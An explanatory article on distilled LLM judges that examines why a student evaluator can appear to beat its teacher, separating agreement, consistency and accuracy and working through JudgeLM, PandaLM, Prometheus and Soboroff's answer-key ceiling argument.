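# When a distilled evaluator appears to surpass its teacher, what has actually been measured

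## What is a distilled evaluator, and what does it mean to say it beats its teacher?

A distilled evaluator is a language model that learns to grade the output of AI systems by copying another model's grades. The model it copies is the teacher, usually a large commercial system, and the distilled evaluator is the student. Both are judges, which are models that read a task and one or more answers and return a score or a preference. Researchers call using a model this way "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

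Judges became popular because most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. A short script can check a sum but not a letter of complaint, which can be written well in many ways. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they give a good letter a lower score if its wording differs. People can grade letters, but someone has to recruit, train and wait for them. A large model with a written rubric returns a grade almost at once. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, count this speed among the main attractions and note that Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models to grade search results for Bing.

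### Why developers train small judges

Evaluators are usually distilled to save money. In *How2Everything* (2026), a project that tests how well models write step-by-step instructions, grading 7,000 answers with OpenAI's GPT-5 costs about $15. LinkedIn's search teams want more than ten million grades a day, which would cost roughly $21,000 daily at the same price per answer. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's solution, a student with eight billion parameters that costs one ninety-second as much to run as its teacher. In October 2026, *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents understand procedures, also gave cost as the reason for training a small open model on 82,000 GPT-5 judgements.

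Privacy matters more in some fields, such as mental health, where a transcript may contain someone's account of self-harm. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) presents a judge for mental health conversations. The student runs on the user's own machine, so a clinic can grade transcripts it could not send to an outside vendor.

A small local judge also stays the same, because developers who hold its weights can run the identical model next year. A vendor can alter or withdraw the model behind its service, often without a clear record, and grades from before and after the change then mean different things. Keeman and Keeman ran into this problem before they had collected any data, when a limit on requests to a preview version of a Google model forced them to switch to another. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that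 outsiders cannot inspect or control a proprietary judge very well.

### From tasks to a score

A developer who wants a judge for everyday questions starts by collecting tasks. LinkedIn samples real search queries, and *How2Everything* mined 980,000 web pages for procedures. The developer then runs several models on the tasks, both weak and strong, so that the judge is trained on bad answers as well as good ones.

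Next, the developer sends the teacher each task with its answers and a rubric, and stores the teacher's output. Here is an invented item.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? |
| Answer A | 16:25. |
| Answer B | 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and 35 minutes after that is 16:15. The train arrives at 16:15. |
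| Teacher's scores | A: 5 out of 10. B: 9 out of 10. |
| Teacher's preference | B |
| Teacher's reason | Answer B explains each step clearly. Answer A gives a time with no working. |

The label is the preference for B, with the scores and the reason attached. It is wrong because the train arrives at 16:25 and Answer B makes a mistake in its last addition. Nothing in the record marks the label as wrong, so the item is stored with the rest.

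Some teachers grade one answer at a time instead of comparing two. In *How2Everything*, GPT-5 lists the critical failures in a set of instructions, which is labeled "has failure" if there is at least one. LinkedIn's teacher gives a grade from 0 to 4 for how well a job or a person fits a query.

Developers rarely train on the teacher's raw verdicts. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and threw out every verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. Le and colleagues added examples of the rarer grades, because a student that sees mostly high grades drifts towards giving them. Keeman and Keeman blended the scores of three teachers, using a psychologist's ratings to guide how much weight each teacher got on each criterion. The label pipeline is everything that produces a label: the teacher's version, the prompt, the sampling, any voting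 or filtering, and any human correction. Two pipelines can use the same teacher and produce different labels, so a claim like "the student beats GPT-5" is ambiguous. It could mean that the student beats one call to GPT-5 or that it beats a filtered set of GPT-5 labels.

The developer now splits the labelled items into a training set and a test set, and fine-tunes the student on the training set. Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of an existing model so that it becomes more likely to produce a given text. If $x_i$ is a task with its answers, $v_i$ the teacher's written reason and $t_i$ the teacher's preference, the student's weights $\theta$ change so as to reduce

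$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(v_i, t_i \mid x_i).$$

This formula does not include the true answer. On the train item, the student gets closer to its training target by preferring B and giving the visible working as its reason.

Last, the developer runs the student on the test set and reports how often its verdicts match the answer key. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) followed this sequence with GPT-4 as the teacher.

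### What the score can mean

The result is a percentage, and it means different things depending on who or what supplied the answer key. Write $s_i$ for the student's verdict on test item $i$, $t_i$ for the teacher's recorded label, $y_i$ for the truth, and $n$ for the number of items. Agreement is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match, whether or not they are right. Accuracy is the share of items on which a verdict matches the truth. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not,

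$$\text{agreement}(s,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i = t_i], \qquad \text{accuracy}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i = y_i].$$

The teacher wrongly prefers B on the train item. If the answer key uses the teacher's labels, a student that correctly prefers A loses a point for disagreeing.

Raw agreement can also look impressive by luck. Take two judges that each pick the first answer on 90% of items, without any connection between them. They will match on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define as

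$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. If the two judges in the example matched on 85% of items, kappa would be only about 0.17.

Self-agreement is how often the teacher gives the same verdict when asked about the same item again. It can be below 100% because language models usually generate text by random sampling. The same measure applies to a student, and it is easy to mistake for quality. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always prefers the first answer would have perfect self-agreement. If the better answer comes first half the time, that judge's accuracy is no better than chance.

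Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. Arithmetic gives one for the train question, but for a letter of complaint researchers have to use a substitute, typically the majority view of several careful people. Getting a decent substitute takes work. In the early pilots for *How2Everything*, many annotators either counted every departure from the reference instructions as a critical failure or overlooked obvious failures in fluent text. The researchers rewrote the training materials and screened the annotators before trusting the labels.

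A stand-in is useful for comparing a student with its teacher if its labels are independent. Independent labels come from a source that doesn't use the teacher's verdicts and whose errors are unrelated to the teacher's or the student's. Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts but had three people label each test item separately. Using human labelers doesn't guarantee independence, because a person who sees the teacher's verdict first and approves it passes on the teacher's mistakes. Dietz and colleagues list this hazard as the "rubber-stamp effect".

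### Why held-out items are not independent labels

Developers have to keep test items out of training to guard against memorisation. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that about 918 of the 1,553 validation items in HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset, were byte-for-byte copies of training items, even after the researchers had removed duplicates within each part of the dataset. Until the researchers deleted these copies, a student could have scored well on most of the test by recall.

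Deleting copies does not change the source of the labels. Suppose the teacher tends to prefer answers that show their working, whether or not they are right. That tendency affects the labels of thousands of training items and also those of the test items, because a random split sends items from one pipeline into both sets. A student that learns the tendency will then be marked correct for it on questions it has never seen, so its generalisation is real but includes the teacher's mistake.

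Dietz and colleagues give a comparison from search engines, using BM25, a classic formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If researchers declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score for its top ten on every query, including queries nobody had tried before. No one would accept that as a test of BM25. Testing a student against its teacher's labels is a little less circular, because the student is a different model and can fail to reproduce them, but the answer key still comes from the system it imitates.

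The problem is older than LLM judges. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied datasets in which a few paid workers had written most of the examples. A worker's phrasing can correlate with the labels, and a model that learns this will look better on a random test split than on examples written by someone else. They recommended that different people write the training and test sets. The parallel is imperfect, because their workers wrote the questions and a teacher may only grade them, but the same remedy applies.

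Separating test items from training items can mislead even careful researchers. Keeman and Keeman kept the psychologist's 173 rated items out of training and concluded that any worry about circularity was "moot". That is true of memorisation, but they had also used the psychologist's ratings to choose which teacher to trust on each criterion. The same person's judgement therefore helped shape the training target and then served as the check on the result.

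### Three claims behind one word

"The student beats its teacher" can mean that the student is more accurate, with verdicts that match the truth more often than the teacher's on the same items. Most readers will understand it this way. Cost and privacy aside, only this meaning gives someone who wants correct grades a reason to prefer the student. To show it, you need independent labels or answers that anyone can check, as in the train example.

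Beating the teacher can mean that the student is more consistent, so its verdicts change less when a developer repeats the question or swaps the order of the answers. Consistency is useful because small differences between systems are hard to see when a judge's verdicts change from run to run. But it isn't evidence of correctness, since a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict each time the question is repeated, even if the second answer is better.

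It can also mean that the student matches a set of recorded labels more closely than the teacher does when run again. Those labels may be the teacher's own earlier verdicts, a filtered selection of them, or a blend of several teachers' verdicts. Keeman and Keeman are unusually open about this. They claim that their judge grades "more faithfully than any single frontier judge", and say this is true by construction because they designed the target to improve on each single judge. But the construction determines only the target, and a student can still copy a good target badly.

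The train item shows that some of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the developer gives the item to the teacher ten more times and gets B six times and A four times. The student, trained on the recorded label, returns B all ten times. The student is more consistent and matches the record more often, ten times against six. But it is less accurate, because the correct verdict is A, which only the teacher ever returned.

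This invented item shows that a student can be more consistent than its teacher, or closer to the record, without being more accurate. It doesn't show how often this happens, and on other items the same steadiness would help. If the recorded label had been A, the student would have won on all three counts.

Such wins are also surprising. Le and colleagues treat the teacher's agreement with human experts as the practical upper limit for the student's, since the student learns by imitating the teacher. Dietz and colleagues quote a related warning from the researcher Soboroff that a language model that supplies the truth data becomes "a ceiling on performance". On either view, a student should at best match its teacher, yet some papers report students that do better. Either those students are more accurate than the labels they learned from, or the scores have measured something else, and the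 question is what evidence could distinguish the two explanations.

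## What does a score against the teacher's own labels measure?

A score against the teacher's own labels measures how closely the student's verdicts match the teacher's. To work out the student's accuracy from this score, a developer would have to know which labels are wrong, and would have corrected them if they did. The difference between agreement and accuracy is easiest to calculate for two-way choices, where one answer is better and every verdict is right or wrong.

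### A teacher that is right on 80% of items

Suppose a teacher picks the better of two answers on each of 100 test items and gets 80 right. The developer uses all 100 verdicts as the answer key, without knowing which 20 are wrong, and scores six judges against it.

| Judge | Score against the teacher's labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the teacher | 100% | 80% |
| A student that corrects 5 of the teacher's errors and adds none | 95% | 85% |
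| A student that corrects none and adds 5 errors of its own | 95% | 75% |
| A perfect judge | 80% | 100% |
| A 90% accurate judge whose errors are independent of the teacher's | 74% | 90% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The perfect judge loses 20 points because it prefers the better answer on the 20 items the teacher got wrong. The 90% accurate judge matches the teacher on 72 of the 80 items the teacher got right. It also matches on 2 of the other 20, where it makes the same errors as the teacher, since a two-way choice has only one wrong answer. A developer who relied on the scores would choose the exact copy and rank the two most accurate judges below both students.

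Both students score 95%, although their accuracies are ten points apart. Each loses five points for departing from the key on five items, even though one student is right on all five and the other is wrong on all five. Because each departs from the key on only five items, both must repeat at least 15 of the teacher's 20 errors.

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains a formula that covers all six rows. Rearranged for a student $s$ and a teacher $t$, it is

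$$\text{agreement}(s,t) = \text{accuracy}(s) - e_t + 2q,$$

where $e_t$ is the teacher's error rate and $q$ is the share of items on which both are wrong. For the 90% accurate judge this gives 0.90 − 0.20 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.74. If none of that judge's errors coincided with the teacher's, it would score 70%. If all of them did, it would score 90%. So two judges can be equally accurate and 20 points apart, and the one that shares more of the teacher's mistakes gets the higher score.

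A score above the teacher's own accuracy is suspicious. By the formula, a student can reach one only if $2q$ is larger than the student's error rate, which means that the teacher made more than half of the student's errors too. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) applied similar reasoning to a model that detects whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had labelled the recordings, and Santhoshkumar estimated that 97.1% of its labels were right and wrote that a measured accuracy much above that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener. The best detector reached only 86.1%, so label errors were not yet limiting its score.

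Correcting for chance lowers the scores but still counts shared mistakes as agreement. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges and found that on MT-Bench, a public set of conversations, Cohen's kappa, which makes this correction, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. If the 100 items have equal numbers of A and B verdicts, the exact copy still gets a kappa of 1, while the perfect judge gets 0.6.

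Two accurate models will often agree even if neither learned from the other, so high agreement between a student and its teacher doesn't prove copying. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) calls this agreement "fidelity" and distinguishes it from the student's performance on new data. To check for copying, the researchers train another student in the same way from a different teacher. If that student matches the first teacher just as often, the agreement comes from both models being good at the task. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and performance in language models. Those experiments used reasoning tasks, so they are indirect evidence about judges.

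### When one mechanism labels everything

Brodley and Friedl (1999) warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* that if one mechanism labels all the data, "the entire dataset contains the same systematic errors". A systematic error is one that the labeller repeats on items of a recognisable kind. They wrote that high accuracy on such a test set may mean that a method has done "an excellent job at fitting to the systematic noise".

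An Intel study from November 2026, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026), fits the description closely. The researchers trained a small model, Laya, to answer set questions about messages, such as which department should handle a complaint. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the 2,818 training messages and the 1,065 test messages, each to fit an intended answer. Qwen then reread each message and answered without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the messages on which the two answers matched. This removes occasional slips, but not mistakes that Qwen makes both times.

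Laya scored 86.9%, which Khan and Misri call "agreement with that labeller". They also had a model from another family label the test messages. Its labels differed from Qwen's on 37 messages (3.5%), and Laya matched Qwen on about 60% of those. Laya scored lower against the second model's labels than against Qwen's in six of the seven groups of test messages, by at most 1.5 points, and the same in the seventh. So Laya agrees slightly more with its own labeller than with the other model, but with only 37 disputed messages and no human labels, nobody can tell how much of that extra agreement is copied error.

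The origin of an answer key is often harder to see than this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases and a model labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with a model, as the researchers acknowledge. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong benchmark labels to older automatic judges and others to mistakes copied from earlier datasets. Even a test set that a student's developers downloaded can therefore contain verdicts from a model like the teacher.

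### Only disagreements can produce a lead

Agreement alone can't settle which of two judges is better, but it does limit the answer. Let $b$ be the share of items on which the student is right and the teacher wrong, and $c$ the share on which the teacher is right and the student wrong. Items that both get right add equally to both accuracies, and items that both get wrong add nothing to either. So

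$$\text{accuracy}(s) - \text{accuracy}(t) = b - c.$$

In a two-way choice, whenever the judges disagree, exactly one of them is right. The disagreement rate $d$ is therefore $b + c$. If $w$ is the share of disagreements that the student wins, then $b = dw$ and $c = d(1-w)$, and

$$\text{accuracy}(s) - \text{accuracy}(t) = d(2w - 1).$$

Both students in the table have $d = 0.05$. The one that corrects the teacher has $w = 1$ and is five points more accurate than the teacher, while the one that adds errors has $w = 0$ and is five points less accurate. A student with $w = 0.5$ would be exactly as accurate as its teacher, however often they disagreed.

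The student's accuracy can exceed the teacher's by at most the rate at which they disagree. A developer who reports 98% agreement with the teacher's verdicts can't also claim a five-point gain in accuracy over those verdicts on the same items. The same limit applies to losses, which is useful to anyone who only wants a cheaper substitute for the teacher. If careful human reviewers have found the teacher to be 80% accurate on these items, a student with 98% agreement must be between 78% and 82% accurate. Without that outside check on the teacher, a student with 98% agreement could have almost any accuracy.

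The identity also means that only disputed items help show which judge is better. Quinn McNemar's 1947 test for paired comparisons uses this fact. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends the test for comparing two classifiers. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 items. Two methods are both right on 7 and both wrong on 4. The new method is right on 8 items where the old one is wrong, and wrong on 1 where the old one is right. Its lead is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 points, and McNemar's test ignores the 11 items on which the methods agree. If the methods were equally good, each would win a disputed item half the time, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would happen in about 4% of such experiments.

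Having few disagreements limits the size of a lead, but it also makes a lead of a given size easier to detect. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) shows why. The difference between two models on a single item is 1 with probability $b$, −1 with probability $c$ and otherwise 0, so its variance is $b + c - (b - c)^2$. For a given lead, $b - c$, this variance shrinks as disagreements become rarer. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 test items are too few to detect a two-point improvement reliably unless the two models agree on about 97.5% of items. The better model would then have to win 90% of the disagreements, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

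If a student and teacher agree on 950 of 1,000 items, which one is more accurate depends only on the other 50. Someone has to adjudicate those items, which means finding out which of the two is right on each. The teacher's labels can't settle this, because scoring against them counts the teacher as right on every disputed item.

### Ties and longer lists of verdicts

Many judges can return "tie" or choose from a list of grades, and two judges can then disagree while both are wrong. If the truth is a tie, the teacher may prefer A and the student B. The difference in accuracy is still $b - c$, but $b + c$ can now be smaller than the disagreement rate, so the formula with $2w - 1$ no longer holds. Writing $l$ for the share of disagreements that the teacher wins, the general version is

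$$\text{accuracy}(s) - \text{accuracy}(t) = d(w - l).$$

Suppose a student and teacher disagree on ten items. The student is right on four, the teacher on three, and neither on the last three. The student is ahead by one item even though it was right on fewer than half of the ten. The disagreement rate is still an upper limit on the lead, and only the disputed items can show which is better.

With more than two possible verdicts, a perfect judge still scores 80% against an 80% accurate teacher, but the 90% accurate judge with independent errors may score below 74%, because two wrong verdicts no longer have to match. When the verdicts are grades, simple agreement also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a student that gives 3 where LinkedIn's teacher gave 4 is penalized as much as one that gives 0.

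These formulas all assume that each item has a true answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found pairs of nearly equivalent answers that have no stable winner. When a student and teacher disagree on such a pair, neither has made a mistake.

### Soboroff's ceiling argument

The warning about "a ceiling on performance" comes from *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). Soboroff works at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, an annual exercise in which research groups test search systems on shared documents and queries. Human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each query, and the systems are scored against those decisions.

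The argument starts from the fact that a search system and an assessor both predict relevance. To score the system, researchers treat the assessor's predictions as the truth. They could equally treat the system's output as the truth and score the assessor. Agreement between judges is symmetric in the same way, so the 95% in the table is also the teacher's score when the student's labels are used as the answer key.

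Soboroff then proves what the article calls the ideal ranking theorem. Let $R$ be the documents that the key lists as relevant to a query. An ideal ranking puts every document in $R$ ahead of all others, and the usual scoring formulas give their highest value to such a ranking. To score higher, another ranking would need a relevant document near the top that the ideal ranking lacks there. But the ideal ranking already has all of $R$ at the top, so the extra document must be outside $R$, where it counts as irrelevant under the key and adds nothing to the score. Soboroff concludes that "No system can outperform the evaluation's answer key."

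A system better than the answer key loses points wherever it corrects the key. For this reason, Soboroff says the "super-human" scores on some benchmarks are "actually just measurement error".

The theorem is sound, and for judges it is nearly true by definition, since no student can match the teacher's recorded labels more than 100% of the time. But it limits only measured performance. The perfect judge in the table is 20 points more accurate than the teacher yet scores 80% against the teacher's labels, and the proof doesn't rule out such a judge. Soboroff accepts this, writing that even if systems better than people exist, a test of this kind can't reveal them. The LinkedIn team assumes that a student can't agree with human experts more than its teacher does, but that is a claim about real performance, which the theorem doesn't support.

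### How badly a flawed key distorts the ranking

Soboroff also predicts that the next generation of models will score lower than the old one on an answer key the old one wrote. Whether this happens depends on where the new models improve. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it does when every judge is right wherever the teacher is right and the judges differ only in how many of the teacher's errors they correct. On questions with two possible answers, each correction loses the judge a point. Against the labels of a teacher with 80% accuracy, a judge with 85% accuracy scores 95%, one with 90% scores 90%, and a perfect one scores 80%, so the scores rank the judges in exactly the reverse of their true order.

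If the judge's errors are instead independent of the teacher's, its score against the same teacher is 20 points plus 0.6 times its accuracy. A judge that improves from 70% to 90% accuracy sees its score rise from 62% to 74%. The measured gain is smaller than the real one, but the more accurate judge still scores higher, so Soboroff's prediction is too general. It holds for a model that improves mainly on items the teacher mislabeled.

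Real cases seem to fall in between. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, to write the answer key for grading ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. They also prove how far off a score can be when we know only how often the key grades a model's answers correctly. If that rate is 80%, the measured score can be as much as 20 points too high, like the exact copy's in the table, or 20 points too low, like the perfect judge's. Two models are then guaranteed to be ranked in the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 40 points.

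Image recognition offers a milder example. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on pictures that earlier models had got wrong, a selection that tends to gather mislabeled pictures. Accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, revealing the hidden performance that Soboroff's argument predicts. But in a comparison that also withdrew credit for naming things that weren't in the picture, the same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the original labels had marked nearly as many of its wrong answers right as right answers wrong. The corrections changed the models' rankings less than their accuracies.

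The distortion is greatest when the systems under test use the same labels they are scored against. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this with the search systems submitted to a TREC track in 2024. They reordered each system's results using labels from Umbrela, an LLM-based relevance grader, and then scored the new rankings against the same labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but those twelve scored only between 0.68 and 0.72 against human labels. Among the top five systems, the order by Umbrela's labels was closer to the reverse of the human order than to the human order itself. The reordering also improved the systems when judged by human labels, so imitating a good grader helped, but the circular score greatly exaggerated the benefit. Unlike these systems, a student does not have the test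 labels, so its advantage should be smaller.

### Where the ceiling does not apply

Soboroff allows that a language model can write a useful answer key if it has privileged information, meaning knowledge of the right answers that the systems under test lack. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) built judges of this kind in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*. For each search topic, they trained a small model on some of one human assessor's decisions and tested it on other documents the same assessor had judged. About 128 decisions per topic were enough to make these judges more reliable than prompted large language models.

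The labels in that test came from the same assessor as the training labels, which looks like the arrangement Brodley and Friedl warned about. It does less harm here because the small model is meant to reproduce the assessor's idea of relevance. By contrast, whether a train arrives at 16:15 or 16:25 doesn't depend on a teacher model's verdict. The teacher could still write an answer key that is better than its ordinary verdicts if it had, say, a worked solution that the student never sees. Even then, Soboroff warns, a later model may be more capable than the one that wrote the key.

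Soboroff's other exception covers tests whose takers did not write the answer key. A language model can meaningfully outscore most people on a standardised exam because the people taking it can also get answers wrong. A teacher that grades its own test items again is in a similar position, since its new verdicts may differ from the ones it recorded.

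## How can a student outscore a teacher who wrote the answer key?

When the answer key is a list of the teacher's recorded verdicts, the teacher scores 100% by definition, and a student can at most tie. A paper that reports a win must therefore have used a different key, a different opponent or a different measure. Published papers do this in five ways and often combine several.

| Route | What happens |
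|---|---|
| Another teacher version or prompt | Researchers run the teacher again, as a newer model or with new instructions, and score the new verdicts against the old ones. |
| Consistency read as accuracy | The student changes its verdicts less often than the teacher, and readers take this to mean that it judges better. |
| Borrowed human agreement | Researchers compare the student's agreement with its teacher to the agreement between people on another dataset. |
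| A quoted baseline | Researchers copy the teacher's score from an earlier paper instead of running the teacher themselves. |
| A richer key | Several teacher verdicts, filters or human corrections go into the key, but the teacher takes the test with a single answer. |

A student that outscores its teacher on a richer answer key may be more accurate than a single call to that teacher, but if its only advantage is consistency, it may be no more accurate.

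### JudgeLM's three comparisons

The students in JudgeLM (2023) are fine-tuned versions of Vicuna, an early open chat model, and their teacher is a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to 105,000 tasks, then trained the students on 100,000 of those tasks and kept 5,000 for validation. They concluded that a specialist judge "can surpass its generalist teacher" on some benchmarks. These are the main comparisons for the largest student, which has 33 billion parameters.

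| Measure | JudgeLM-33B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4's labels on the validation set | 89.03% | 82%, the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench |
| Same verdict after swapping the two answers | 91.36% | 85.82% for GPT-4 |
| Agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test | 75.18% | 66.47%, a GPT-4 score from the PandaLM paper |

It isn't clear who wrote the validation labels. Above their main results, Zhu and colleagues call GPT-4's annotations the ground truth, but elsewhere they say they re-annotated every validation item themselves to match human preference. According to an appendix, GPT-4 made a preliminary judgement, the researchers labelled the item without seeing that judgement, and they then compared the two and refined the result.

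If the final labels are GPT-4's own, no student can beat GPT-4 on them. If the researchers changed some of them, GPT-4's original verdicts would score below 100%, and that score would be the right comparison for the student's 89.03%. But the researchers leave GPT-4's agreement blank in the table that compares it with the student. The table shows the student ahead of its teacher on only one overall quality measure, consistency.

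### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

The 89% is how often a model matches GPT-4, while the 82% is how often people match each other on a different set of questions. An exact copy of GPT-4 would score 100% and so "surpass" human agreement by 18 points, no matter how many mistakes GPT-4 made.

A judge could agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if people had labelled the same items. Suppose two people each pick the better answer on 90% of two-way choices and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect judge would agree with either of them on 90%. That rate is higher because only one of the two sets of verdicts contains errors.

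Passing 82% doesn't make a model better than a person either. If three such people vote, their majority is right on 97.2% of items ($0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1$). A model that is right on 87% of items, with errors independent of theirs, matches that majority on

$$0.87 \times 0.972 + 0.13 \times 0.028 \approx 0.85.$$

The student agrees with the majority label 85% of the time, which is higher than the 82% agreement between people, yet it is less accurate than any of them. The fair comparison is with a fourth person marked against the same majority, who would score 88%.

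Human agreement also depends on which items researchers keep. For the PandaLM test, Wang and colleagues started with 2,500 items and dropped those on which their three annotators disagreed most, which left about 1,000. On these, the annotators' average kappas were 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so the annotators agreed with each other on at least 85% of items. JudgeLM-33B matched the human labels on 75.18% of the same test, about ten points below the human figure. The student appeared to beat people by seven points when the human figure came from a different dataset.

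### A steadier student

JudgeLM's lead in consistency is easy to believe, because Zhu and colleagues trained for it. They added copies of training items with the two answers in reverse order and switched GPT-4's scores to match, so the student trained on many examples in which the order of the answers didn't affect the verdict.

A smaller experiment shows that this had little to do with matching the labels. With a seven-billion-parameter student and 3,500 training items, swapping raised consistency from 73.45% to 78.89%, but agreement with the validation labels rose only from 75.87% to 76.51%. Having the model write an explanation before scoring, instead of swapping, raised consistency by about a point and slightly lowered agreement.

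The large student also shows order effects. Swapping the answers produced verdict changes that favoured the first answer on 6.10% of all items and the second on 8.10% for GPT-4, compared with 5.55% and 3.09% for JudgeLM-33B. The student's verdicts change less often, but the changes are slightly more lopsided.

### The cost of quoting an opponent's score

The PandaLM result is the best evidence of the three. Three hired annotators supplied the labels, JudgeLM was not trained on that dataset, and 49% of the test items are kinds of task that JudgeLM's own dataset lacks, such as summarising and business questions. The weak part is GPT-4's score of 66.47%, which Zhu and colleagues copied from the PandaLM paper. They were therefore comparing JudgeLM with GPT-4 as another team had set it up.

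*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges from 2023 on each other's test sets, along with a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The scores it reports on the PandaLM test differ widely from the earlier ones.

| Judge | Zhu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.47% (copied) | 75.78% (later version) |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.26% (copied) | 68.97% |
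| JudgeLM-7B | 65.07% | 68.17% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 75.18% | – |

JudgeLM-33B leads its original teacher's copied score by nearly nine points, but it trails the later GPT-4 by about six items out of 999. The later GPT-4 did not write JudgeLM's training labels, so its score doesn't prove that the original teacher was equally good, and the student may well have beaten the original. But PandaLM-7B's score also moved by almost ten points between the two tables. Copied scores can be that far off, so a nine-point lead over one is hard to trust.

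Changing only the prompt can shift GPT-4's score by more than JudgeLM's reported lead. Huang and colleagues tested the same GPT-4 on the PandaLM test with two different prompts. It scored 77.08% when asked to reason before giving its verdict and 64.86% when given a few worked examples instead, a difference of about 12 points.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in their own test on MM-Vet, a set of questions about images, where people had labelled the answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. JudgeLM-33B agreed with the human labels on 91.74% of answers. GPT-4, its teacher, agreed on 86.70% with no examples in its prompt and 95.58% with seven, so whether the student outscored its teacher depended on the teacher's prompt.

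### When GPT-4 loses on GPT-4's key

Huang and colleagues' oddest result concerns Prometheus, a judge that Kim and colleagues released in 2023. Prometheus grades one answer at a time against a written rubric. GPT-4 produced the instructions, answers and grades for both training and testing. The score is a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

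| Judge | Correlation with the test grades |
|---|---|
| Prometheus, 13 billion parameters | 0.864 |
| DeBERTa classifier trained on the same data | 0.835 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 0.742 |

DeBERTa is a text classifier about one twentieth the size of a seven-billion-parameter model. It writes no explanations and can't hold a conversation. It probably outscored the later GPT-4 because the test rewards knowledge of how an earlier GPT-4 graded under one particular procedure. DeBERTa was trained on thousands of those grades, and the later GPT-4 had seen none. This explanation is simpler than supposing that DeBERTa understands rubrics better than GPT-4 does, which we would have to accept if these numbers measured accuracy.

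Comparing the students with each other supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues trained three models on Prometheus's data: DeBERTa, a Vicuna that writes its grade as text, and a Vicuna that outputs the grade directly. The three models' grades correlated at 0.954 to 0.977 with each other, but at only about 0.63 with those of the later GPT-4. The shared labels led the models to grade almost alike despite their different architectures.

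The students' scores also correlated more strongly with each other than with the labels, where the correlations were between 0.826 and 0.846. The students seem to have learned the consistent part of GPT-4's grading and left out the rest. That could be an improvement if the rest was mostly sampling noise, which training can average away. It could also mean that all three learned the same bias. Either explanation would produce these correlations, and the test has no independent labels to distinguish them.

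The same thing happens on JudgeLM's own validation set. The later GPT-4 matched 84.24% of the labels there, while JudgeLM-33B had matched 89.03% in the original paper. The five-point gap is only approximate because the two teams' set-ups differ somewhat, but someone comparing the two numbers would conclude that the student reproduces GPT-4's judgments better than GPT-4 does.

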